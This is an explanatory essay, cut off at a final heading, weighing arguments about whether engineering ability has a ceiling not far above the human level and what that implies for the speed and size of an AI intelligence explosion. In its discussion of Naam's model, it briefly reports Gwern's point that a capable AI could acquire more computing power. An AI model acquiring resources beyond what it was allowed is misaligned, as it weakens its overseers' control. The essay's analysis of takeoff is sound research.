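# Is there a ceiling on engineering ability not far above the human level, and what would it mean for AI takeoff?

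## What would a ceiling on engineering ability be?

AI systems do a growing share of the world's engineering, including some of the research that improves AI. Some people who study where this leads expect AI engineers to become vastly better than the best human ones. Others think engineering problems are hard in themselves, so any mind would end up only moderately ahead. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Noah Smith quotes on the blog *Noahpinion* (2026), compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder: once the ball is very nearly a sphere, more work changes little. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by contrast, calls a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, "at least" for AI collectives and organisations.

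Engineering ability here means how good a result an engineer or researcher gets from a given amount of time, information, computing power and experiments. Time is measured at the engineer's own working pace, so running the same mind on a faster chip does not make it more able. A ceiling is a level of ability that no engineer can pass, or can pass only with effort that grows out of proportion to the gain. The second kind is a soft ceiling. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reproduces his formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. In these terms, a soft ceiling is a range of ability where recalcitrance rises so steeply that extra effort brings almost no improvement.

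Few people deny that limits exist. Most of the disagreement is about headroom, the distance between the best humans and the ceiling. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that there are real limits on how well any mind can predict the world, but points out that humans need not be near them. Sotala also distinguishes how far AI could surpass humans from how easily it could do so. Both matter for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Takeoffs can also differ in size, which a ceiling directly limits.

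The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a large and rapid takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any accelerating AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research.

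Good's argument starts from a machine far above the human level, which nobody could build if the ceiling were low. The chain of ever better designers that follows must also stop at the ceiling, wherever it is. Good could only guess how far above the human level machines could go. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, a machine costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. Someone who believes in a low ceiling would expect twice the money to buy either a slightly better engineer or two machines like the first.

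### Quality, speed and number

Two engineers of the same kind can still be worth much more than one. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises three ways Bostrom distinguished for a system to outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and works best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The notes compare these to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

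A ceiling on engineering ability would limit the quality of AI engineers, but not their number or speed. If the best possible AI engineer were only as able as the best human, its owner could still run a million copies of it, each at ten times the human pace. Smith argues on *Noahpinion* that the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas AI labour is a form of capital, and an economy can build more of it by reinvesting its output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that in the ten years after AI reaches parity with human researchers, AI research capability would grow by a factor of between ten billion and a hundred trillion. These figures are extrapolated from current trends in computing and software, and they measure the effort going into research, not how much it would achieve.

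The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has a name for growth of this sort. Several recent models of AI progress set the total amount of AI labour, L, equal to computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software, A:

L = C × A

Doubling A doubles the workforce without making any worker more able. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. If the ceiling is low, that work would yield little, and the actual outcome would be close to the lower bound.

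A low ceiling would also contradict Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, which gives all three the same "indirect reach". If minds much better than the best human ones are impossible or prohibitively expensive, faster or more numerous minds could not produce them. The hedge in *From AGI to ASI* matters for the same reason. Its claim is about collectives and organisations, which could far surpass humanity even if no single member were much better than a very good human engineer.

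Progress could also be slow for reasons unrelated to the engineers' ability. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, gives the example of a crane operator, who needs real skill but can never lift faster than the crane. Hardware limits AI research in a similar way, since training a leading model takes a lot of time and money whoever designs it. While engineers wait for an experiment to finish, an outside observer would find it hard to tell a brilliant one from a mediocre one.

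### Six places where progress could stop

The word "ceiling" covers several different obstacles. Ord lists six, which are summarized in the table. The right-hand column, which is not Ord's, shows whether each obstacle would hold back every possible engineer or only some.

| Ceiling | What sets it | Would it bind every mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must run experiments to learn, can lose an unbalanced game, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents | Yes |
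| Intelligence per unit of resource | With the best possible algorithms and hardware, resources still run out: the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Yes, at a given level of resources |
| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | No, a different kind of hardware would lift it |
| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | No, a different kind of algorithm would lift it |
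| Training data | Existing data leave out a great deal, especially what people know but do not put into words | No, a system with better data, or one that needs less, would get past it |
| Earlier stalls | Some flaw in the starting AI halts the climb before any other limit applies | No, a different starting point would avoid it |

People who say that engineering is intrinsically difficult mean both the limits of intelligence itself and one version of the limit per unit of resource. Second Thoughts describes how the two might combine. In a complex problem, the possibilities multiply with every added part, so each further step in ability takes far more resources than the one before, and humans may already be at the point where the next step takes too many to be practical. A mind with enough computing power could still find a better answer, so the limit would appear as a shortage of computing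 power even though the problem itself caused it.

The remaining four are facts about a particular technology. Any of them could hold AI near the human level for years, and the world would look much as it would under an intrinsic ceiling until someone found a better chip or learning method. So a stall in today's neural networks would be weak evidence for intrinsic difficulty, although it would matter a great deal for forecasts of the next decade. Ord also warns that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational, when it might level off far below that. Explosions that started from different technologies might level off at different heights, whereas an intrinsic ceiling would stop them all at about the same height, given the same resources.

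### How far is "moderately"?

Anyone who says the ceiling lies "moderately" above the best humans is assuming some way to measure the distance. Ord argues that how to measure it is a neglected problem. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still need a rule for turning the ranks into numbers, and the same progress can look different under different reasonable rules.

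Chess shows this well. In the Bradley–Terry model each player has a strength, s, and the odds that one player beats another are simply the ratio of their strengths. (This ignores draws.) The familiar Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, with constants that chess organisations chose for convenience:

Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a human champion and gains 400 points in each of three successive periods.

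| Lead in Elo points | Odds of beating the champion | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

When a chess program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially. Its share of games won rises quickly and then flattens, as if the program had hit a ceiling, though it is improving as steadily as before. Ord observes that writers often describe progress in computer chess as linear when they could equally have called it exponential.

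Some facts about ability do not depend on the scale used to measure it. If there is a best possible chess player, it is the best on every scale, and if strength can grow without bound, so can its logarithm. But a percentage cannot pass 100 however strong the player becomes, so a curve that levels off near 100% is no evidence of a ceiling on ability. Whether a lead of 1,200 points is large or moderate depends on what the lead is meant to achieve, not on any fact about chess, and the same is true of a lead in engineering.

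One candidate unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is three or more standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight billion people would be a little over six above it. No human would score higher, so we don't know what a machine at "ten standard deviations" could do. The unit also measures how rare an engineer's ability is, which may not reflect how much more that engineer gets done.

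Output per hour is a more relevant measure. Second Thoughts offers a simple model of how it depends on talent. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Big projects have many layers of planning, so the differences compound, and an engineer who is 20% better at each of ten layers would be about six times as productive overall. There could therefore be a low ceiling on each small skill and still a fairly large gap in results. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI's advantage in AI research would be nearer to a factor of three or a factor of a thousand. Output per hour doesn't separate quality from speed, unless the hours are hours of thinking at the engineer's own pace. It also can't measure the gap between two engineers on a project that the weaker one would never have finished.

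Most AI benchmarks measure the share of problems solved, which has the same defect as the last column in the chess table. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small step, but it means failing one time in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. Ord makes the point with the average time between failures, which can go to infinity as the share of correct answers reaches 100%. A perfect score on a fixed set of problems is also weak evidence of how a system would do on harder ones.

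The remaining measure is the number of ordinary engineers it would take to match one better engineer. Good half-jokingly used a unit of this kind when he put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated worth to the world. Counting people gives an exchange rate between quality and number, which we need to tell whether a huge workforce can make up for a low ceiling. But the rate varies with the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. For some problems the rate may be infinite, because no number of ordinary engineers would ever have the necessary idea.

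None of the four suits every purpose. The count of people seems the most useful here, provided that the comparison holds everything except quality fixed and that the people counted are top engineers, since headroom is measured from the best humans.

### A version that evidence could test

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, have shown what a testable claim of this sort looks like. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction names a task and an opponent, and it could turn out false. For engineering, a comparable low-ceiling claim would be:

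*On most of the engineering problems that matter for technical progress, a single copy of the best AI engineer anyone could build would do no better than about ten of the best human engineers working together, given the same information, experiments and computing power, and the same hours of work at their own pace.*

The figure of ten is a convention. Someone who believes in a low ceiling might prefer three or thirty, while someone who believes in large headroom would say a thousand, or that no number of people would be enough. The claim that the ceiling is low would gain support if AI's lead over experts levelled off on open-ended problems, measured on a scale with no built-in maximum, and if AI systems with quite different designs levelled off at about the same point. It would lose support if single AI systems kept solving problems that hundreds of experts had worked on for years with the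 same information, and did so without simply thinking for longer or trying more things.

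## Why might hard problems hold AI close to the human level?

The ceiling could be low even if human engineers aren't especially good. If engineering problems grow much faster than the effort anyone can bring to them, a far better mind might get only a little further than we do. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicts that AI will meet these limits once it reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", which is roughly the factor of ten in the low-ceiling claim above. People who hold this view usually appeal to the number of possibilities, the unpredictability of the world, or theorems about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

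### Too many possibilities

Second Thoughts reaches this idea by comparing tasks. Computers beat people at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor. They win almost every game of chess, but by a smaller, though still large, margin. When the essay appeared, they could not match a competent human at software engineering. The lead seemed to shrink as the task became more open-ended, and the essay suggests that the cause might be a combinatorial explosion, the multiplying of possibilities described earlier. The pattern is weak evidence of a low ceiling, because computers will have only a small lead at tasks where they have just begun to compete, however high the ceiling is.

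The explosion itself is simple arithmetic. Suppose an engineer faces 10 options at each step of a design, and each choice leads to 10 more. There are then 100 two-step plans, 1,000 three-step plans, and so on. With b options per step, an engineer who can evaluate N plans can examine all of them to a depth of

d = log N / log b

When there are 10 options at every step, planning one step further ahead multiplies the number of possible plans by ten. A machine that searches a million times as many plans as a human can therefore plan only 6 steps further ahead.

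*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes an experiment on these diminishing returns. Stockfish, a leading chess program, generated 100 test positions by playing itself for 20 moves. It then chose a move in each under a series of search limits, each double the last. The benchmark was the three moves it ranked best after examining 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours. Stockfish was just as likely to choose the best move after examining 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

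However, the benchmark also came from Stockfish, so the experiment measured how soon extra search stops changing Stockfish's move, which may differ from how close that move is to the best possible one. If Stockfish evaluates a certain kind of position incorrectly, it may do so at every search depth. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself notes that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, beat Stockfish by a wide margin in a 1,000-game match. It also estimates that a player who found a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

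Better judgement means a smaller b in the formula, because a good engineer dismisses most options at a glance and spends time only on the live ones. The table shows how far ahead an engineer can see with a million evaluations as the number of live options falls, and how many evaluations an engineer who considered all ten options would need to see equally far.

| Live options per step | Steps ahead with a million evaluations | Evaluations needed with ten options |
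|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 1 million |
| 5 | 8.6 | about 400 million |
| 3 | 12.6 | about 4 trillion |
| 2 | 19.9 | about 10²⁰ |
| 1.5 | 34.1 | about 10³⁴ |

Cutting the live options from ten to three helps as much as having nearly four million times the computing power, and it helps even more when there is more computing power to start with. So the combinatorial explosion limits brute search much more than it limits skill. Sotala makes a similar point from research on human experts. Novices tend to deliberate over all the options, while experts have learned the few cues that matter and often see at once what to do. AI systems also cannot work through every possibility and have to learn the regularities of their field.

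The reply has a weakness, because judgement can discard the wrong options. If an engineer has a 5% chance at each step of throwing out the option the best plan needs, that plan has a 54% chance of surviving 12 steps and only a 17% chance of surviving 34. To look much further ahead, an engineer needs judgement that is more reliable as well as more selective. *Second Thoughts* raises the possibility that picking the right facts out of a large memory becomes exponentially harder as intelligence rises. If so, judgement could have a low ceiling, but we can't learn that from counting branches.

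### An unpredictable world

Sotala treats intelligence largely as the ability to predict which actions will serve one's goals, and reports an argument by Anderson (2010) and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) that this ability has limits. The world is so complex that looking further ahead means evaluating exponentially more possibilities. Noise also builds up, and many kinds of longer forecast need exponentially more measurements. So past some point, they argue, more intelligence helps little.

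Chaotic systems show this most clearly. In such a system a small error in the starting measurement grows by some factor, g, in each unit of time. If the starting error is e and the largest tolerable error is E, the forecast remains useful for a time

T = log (E / e) / log g

which has the same form as the search formula. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* works through an example in which an object's position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. If an observer knows the starting position to within an angstrom, about the width of an atom, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends that to 74 seconds. Even with an error as small as the Planck length, which the paper takes as the limit of any possible measurement, the forecast would reach only about three times as far as the original one.

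AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did a similar calculation for pinball. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) put the limit for weather forecasts at about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. They regard such limits as proof that some abilities have a low ceiling for any mind, but grant that many other tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, machines have far surpassed people at chess, and nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball.

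Lawrence has since asked whether there might be a general law of this kind. In *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (2026), Lawrence compares today's promises of superintelligence to the perpetual-motion cars promised in 1925, and asks whether both are impossible for the same reason. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) outlines how a proof might work. Perfect prediction would require the laws of nature, complete data and enough computation, so a proof that any of these is unattainable might rule out a mind that predicts everything. Lawrence does not know whether such a proof exists. Even if it did, it would rule out only perfection and would not show that humans are close to the limit. Lawrence has agreed with Bostrom that the limit is probably well above the human level.

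Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting political events, as evidence that humans need not be near these limits. Random guessing scores 0.5 in the contest, and lower scores are better. In the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, although they had no special expertise on most of the questions.

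So most forecasters were well short of whatever limit the world sets on forecasting accuracy. But superforecasters are human, so the contest did not measure how far a forecaster could surpass the best humans. Sotala also notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. That limit may apply to any mind, or only to the people who have tried so far.

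Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that intelligence matters less the further ahead one has to plan. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose decisions play out over longer periods. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts that the advantage of intelligence shrinks over long horizons, but sees no evidence that it shrinks nearly to zero.

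Engineers, unlike forecasters, can also change the system they are working on. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the source of the calculation above, pointed out that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. They catch it on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it predictably, so they seldom need to know where a ball will be after 12 bounces. The plasma in a fusion reactor is also chaotic, and fast controllers hold it in place by correcting small deviations before they grow. One commenter described speed, quality of prediction and strength of intervention as substitutes, so an engineer with very fast controls can manage with crude forecasts.

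Much of engineering consists of making things predictable in this way, so chaos probably limits engineers less than it limits weather forecasters. Chaos still matters when a design has to work inside something the engineer can't control, such as a patient's body or a market. Some processes are also what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he calls this a "hard limit" on what AI can do in science. A brilliant engineer would have to simulate or build such a process to see what it does, just as an ordinary one would.

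### Problems that are provably hard

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that talk of superintelligence is vague, whereas computational complexity theory gives "hardness" a precise meaning that applies to every possible program. Adams's main examples are NP-complete problems. Anyone can check a proposed answer to such a problem efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to find an answer. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion trips. Engineers meet similar problems when they lay out chips or schedule factories. Most specialists believe that no efficient general method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, Adams expects hard problems to limit AI much as they limit us.

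The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks this kind of argument into steps and thinks each one is questionable or false. The steps are that most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are hard in the technical sense, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, that solving them brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards have small consequences in the long run.

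The argument is weakest where it applies the theorems to engineers' work. A hardness result typically concerns a method that finds the exact best answer in every possible case, as the cases grow without limit, while an engineer usually needs a good answer to one particular case. Gwern reports that people have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem. For example, they can put barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that is bad at finding its way doesn't need better vision.

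These successes also suggest a different kind of low ceiling. If a tour is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, no mind can shorten it by more than that. On well-defined problems where good methods already come close to the optimum, a better engineer could find an answer faster or more cheaply, but the answer would hardly improve. Most of the room for improvement must be in problems where nobody knows how far current designs are from the best, or where the main difficulty is deciding what to build.

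Complexity theory can still be a useful guide. A commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a discussion of Gwern's essay, called it a decent rule of thumb for difficulty, especially when it describes typical cases and approximate answers. For some problems, even a good approximation is provably hard to find if P ≠ NP. Cryptographers deliberately choose cases that seem hard for everyone, but Gwern notes that spies often get around the mathematics by stealing keys or tampering with hardware.

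The theorems apply equally to people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that P ≠ NP has no bearing on the difference between humans and machines. To outdo us, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

The writer Ramez Naam, in blog posts that Gwern also quotes, applies the idea of hardness to AI research itself. He calculates that if the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its ability, an AI twice as able as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as able as itself. That figure assumes that a team can build only a mind equal to itself, but the team in his example built one twice as able. If we start from the team's actual result and give each generation the same time and computing power, successive AIs have 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times the team's ability, and level off at 4 times.

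So Naam's broader conclusion, that progress of this kind levels off, still holds after the correction. But the level it reaches depends almost entirely on the assumed difficulty. The table applies the same model to other assumptions, with ability measured in multiples of the original team's.

| Difficulty of building a mind twice as able | Where ability levels off |
|---|---|
| 8 times as hard | 2.8 |
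| 4 times as hard | 4 |
| 2.8 times as hard | 8 |
| 2.3 times as hard | 64 |
| 2.1 times as hard | about 38,000 |
| 2 times as hard | never |

Nobody has measured the number in the left-hand column. The low-ceiling view is right only if that number is around three or more, and complexity theory doesn't establish that it is. Gwern also objects to holding resources fixed, since a capable AI could acquire more computing power.

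### What the arguments leave open

When a problem takes exponentially more resources as it gets larger, the size one can solve grows only with the logarithm of the resources. The same is true of how far ahead one can see in a blind search or a chaotic forecast. This is good evidence against the idea that a machine with a million times our computing power would be a million times more capable. It also rules out a superintelligence that could foresee a long chain of chaotic events and plan around it.

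These arguments imply a ceiling near the human level only if the best engineers already judge, model and approximate about as well as any mind could. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* frames this as the question of whether people have already found most of the world's predictable structure. Anyone who thinks they have must explain why human engineers still make progress, and the essay argues that there is no principled reason to assume little structure is left. That seems right, though it would also be a mistake to assume that a great deal is left in every field.

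A temporary stall near the human level is easier to defend than a permanent one. The first AI systems to do engineering learn largely from what people have written, so they may start with roughly human habits in choosing which options to consider. If their judgement is no better than ours, extra computing power will take them only a few steps further. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI will top out at about the level of a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know, and that could be a fair description of this first generation.

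Later systems might learn more from the results of their own designs, as AlphaZero did from its own games, and so develop better judgement than their teachers. The stall could still last for years if each round of learning requires slow experiments. There might also be no stall at all. Evolution shaped human brains for survival, and an AI trained specifically for engineering could pass the human level in its first generation. One commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* agreed that growth would eventually flatten, but expected it to do so "at far stronger than human level".

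## Are human minds near the limit of what minds can do?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that human minds are not near the limit. In a passage quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". On this view, we built one because we were the first species able to, not because our minds are especially suited to it. The reasoning seems to be that culture changes much faster than brains do. Once a species is just clever enough to pass on its tools and improve them, it can go from farming to spaceflight in about ten thousand years, which gives evolution little time to make it cleverer. So the first species to build a civilisation should be only slightly cleverer than the minimum required.

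Bostrom's argument is about how far humans are from the minimum, not how far the minimum is from the ceiling. A species that had only just reached the minimum would be in our position whether the best possible mind was slightly better than its own or a million times better. The argument does show that we have no special reason to expect the minimum and the ceiling to coincide. If we knew only that the ceiling was somewhere in the six orders of magnitude above the minimum, and thought each one equally likely, there would be a one in six chance that it was no more than ten times the minimum. But someone who thinks that problems get harder very steeply would put most of the probability in that range, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think they are wrong.

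Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, points out in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years. He infers that each addition to brain size brought a larger benefit than the one before, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. So the returns to larger brains were apparently not diminishing as evolution approached the human level. However, the benefits that matter in evolution are surviving offspring, and larger brains may have helped mainly through language or social skill rather than engineering.

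*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that evolution shaped brains for survival, whereas developers can train an AI directly for research. Such an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is five years old. The brain is also at a disadvantage in learning because it can't copy what one group of neurons has learned to another, as some artificial networks do. And if the rules for training AI efficiently also apply to brains, a network as large as ours would learn most efficiently from about 10,000 times more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

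This is a better argument for headroom than Bostrom's, because it is based on specific things a machine could do differently. But we can't tell from it how much better an engineer would become after a million years of study. In most of engineering, practice has to include finding out what works, so a student can't practise indefinitely just by thinking, as one can in mathematics.

### The brain as hardware

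The case that human minds are near the limit starts with the energy a brain uses. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the science writer Douglas Fox asks why evolution doesn't give us more neurons or faster ones. The human brain is 2% of our body weight but uses 20% of the energy we burn at rest. Larger brains need longer connections, which delay signals unless the axons, the fibres that carry them, also get thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster.

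Smaller neurons, packed more tightly, would shorten the distances. Primates already pack their neurons more tightly than rodents do. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with our 1.4. But shrinking neurons further makes them noisy. Neurons produce signals by opening protein valves called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference, but in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide it can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred.

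Simon Laughlin, the Cambridge neuroscientist whose group calculated the noise limit, expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on brains. Any such limits would apply to neurons, which evolution has had to work with for half a billion years, whereas engineers can abandon one kind of chip and design another. For more general evidence, the article cites the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, who points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. Such convergence may mean there is little left to improve in tasks that, unlike engineering, animals have faced for hundreds of millions of years.

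Jacob Cannell makes a broader claim in *Brain Efficiency*, a long online essay, which is that the brain is close to what physics allows for any ordinary computer. The starting point is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer can give off when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that a practical machine must use far more. A switch that seldom makes errors needs about 1 electronvolt, sending a bit along a wire uses energy for every nanometre, and a synapse does a kind of analogue multiplication that takes thousands of electronvolts. Cannell adds up these energies and concludes that the brain is within roughly one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. The brain's slowness also makes sense, because the same circuits running at the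 speed of a modern chip would use about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun.

Cannell concludes that if the brain is near the physical limit of efficiency, takeoff will be slower after AI reaches the human level, because AI will have used up most of the possible hardware improvement just to match us. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could still improve a millionfold after that point.

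*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that the laws of thermodynamics don't require computation to use this much energy. A machine can recover some of the energy it uses to represent a bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's estimate for an analogue circuit is about 6,000 electronvolts. Information can also move without using energy, as it does on a hard drive drifting through space. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell answered that his claim covered only conventional computers, which lose that energy as heat, and that machines able to recover it may never be practical. With that qualification, the two sides disagree more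 about what engineers will be able to build than about physics.

Even if Cannell is right about conventional computers, the limit applies to thinking per watt, and a machine can use far more watts than a brain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared this to flight, where birds use energy efficiently but a plane burning jet fuel crosses the Atlantic much faster. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized AI on the chips of the time would need about a kilowatt, a hundred times what a brain uses, and agreed that the cost of that power would hardly matter next to the cost of a human worker.

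Extra power can easily run more minds, but raising the ceiling on ability would require a better mind. The brain's physical limits don't seem to prevent that. A signal in a wire, at about half the speed of light, could cross a 100-metre building in under a microsecond, while the fastest axons take about a millisecond to carry a signal the length of a brain. A machine could therefore be far larger than a brain without the delays that make large brains inefficient.

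Whether a larger mind would be a much better engineer depends on its algorithms, which Cannell's physical analysis doesn't cover. Another commenter suggested that there may be good algorithms evolution could never have used, because they need a thousand sequential steps for a task the brain has to finish in far fewer. Cannell thinks the brain's software is also fairly efficient, citing the success of brain-like neural networks, but calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". Cannell also agreed with a commenter that humans being the first species to reach this level of intelligence is little evidence about the limits of biology.

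### People with their tools

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues that comparing brains misses the point because most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in language, books, machines and institutions. A clever human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He says that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that a single AI could no more design its own successor than a single person could. He adds that if our brains were what held us back, exceptionally intelligent people would have exceptional power over the world, and they do not.

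Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans, because someone judging by the cleverest chimpanzees would not have expected any mind to build rockets and reach the moon. All humans have brains of about the same size and design, so the differences in ability between them are little evidence of what a different design could do. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything that human players had learned and written down over the game's history.

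Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across every possible problem. Aaronson called the use of this theorem to show anything about the limits of AI "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explains why with a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to Laplace puts the probability of another head at

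(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Someone who always predicts a 73% chance of heads will do best if the coin lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule will do almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can do better still by noticing a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails. None of these methods can predict a truly random sequence, but the world has patterns, so some minds are more general than others. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical extreme, considers every program that could have produced the data. It would be more general than a person, though no real computer could run it.

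Yudkowsky seems right that we can't find the ceiling by looking at the best humans. Go is a poor guide to how high the ceiling is, because its rules are known exactly and a program can play millions of games quickly. Engineers often have to test an idea in the real world and wait for the result, and this is the strongest part of Chollet's argument. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience, but says nobody has shown that it needs a lot. The rest of what civilisation provides wouldn't give people an advantage over an AI, which can read the same books and use the same tools.

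In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters in comparing people with AI is power over the environment, which people have gained through technology while their biology has hardly changed. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They think the main human handicap is speed, which matters in only a few areas, such as chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Where a real-world task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for that part and stay in charge of the rest.

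Comparing an AI with people who can use it helps us ask who will be in control, but it can't show whether ability has a ceiling near the human level. People who have an AI can always follow its recommendations, so they need never do worse than the AI alone, however capable it becomes. To learn about human limits, we have to compare AI with people who have only weaker tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where AI far outperforms people. They think many others depend so much on chance that some error is unavoidable, and that people are already "essentially near that limit". Their two examples are geopolitical forecasting, where they expect AI to gain no meaningful lead over trained teams with simple automated tools, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They doubt that existing experiments on persuasion show much, because the subjects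 had little to lose. In some tests, subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they could give up a £20 bonus to charity.

### The forecasting test

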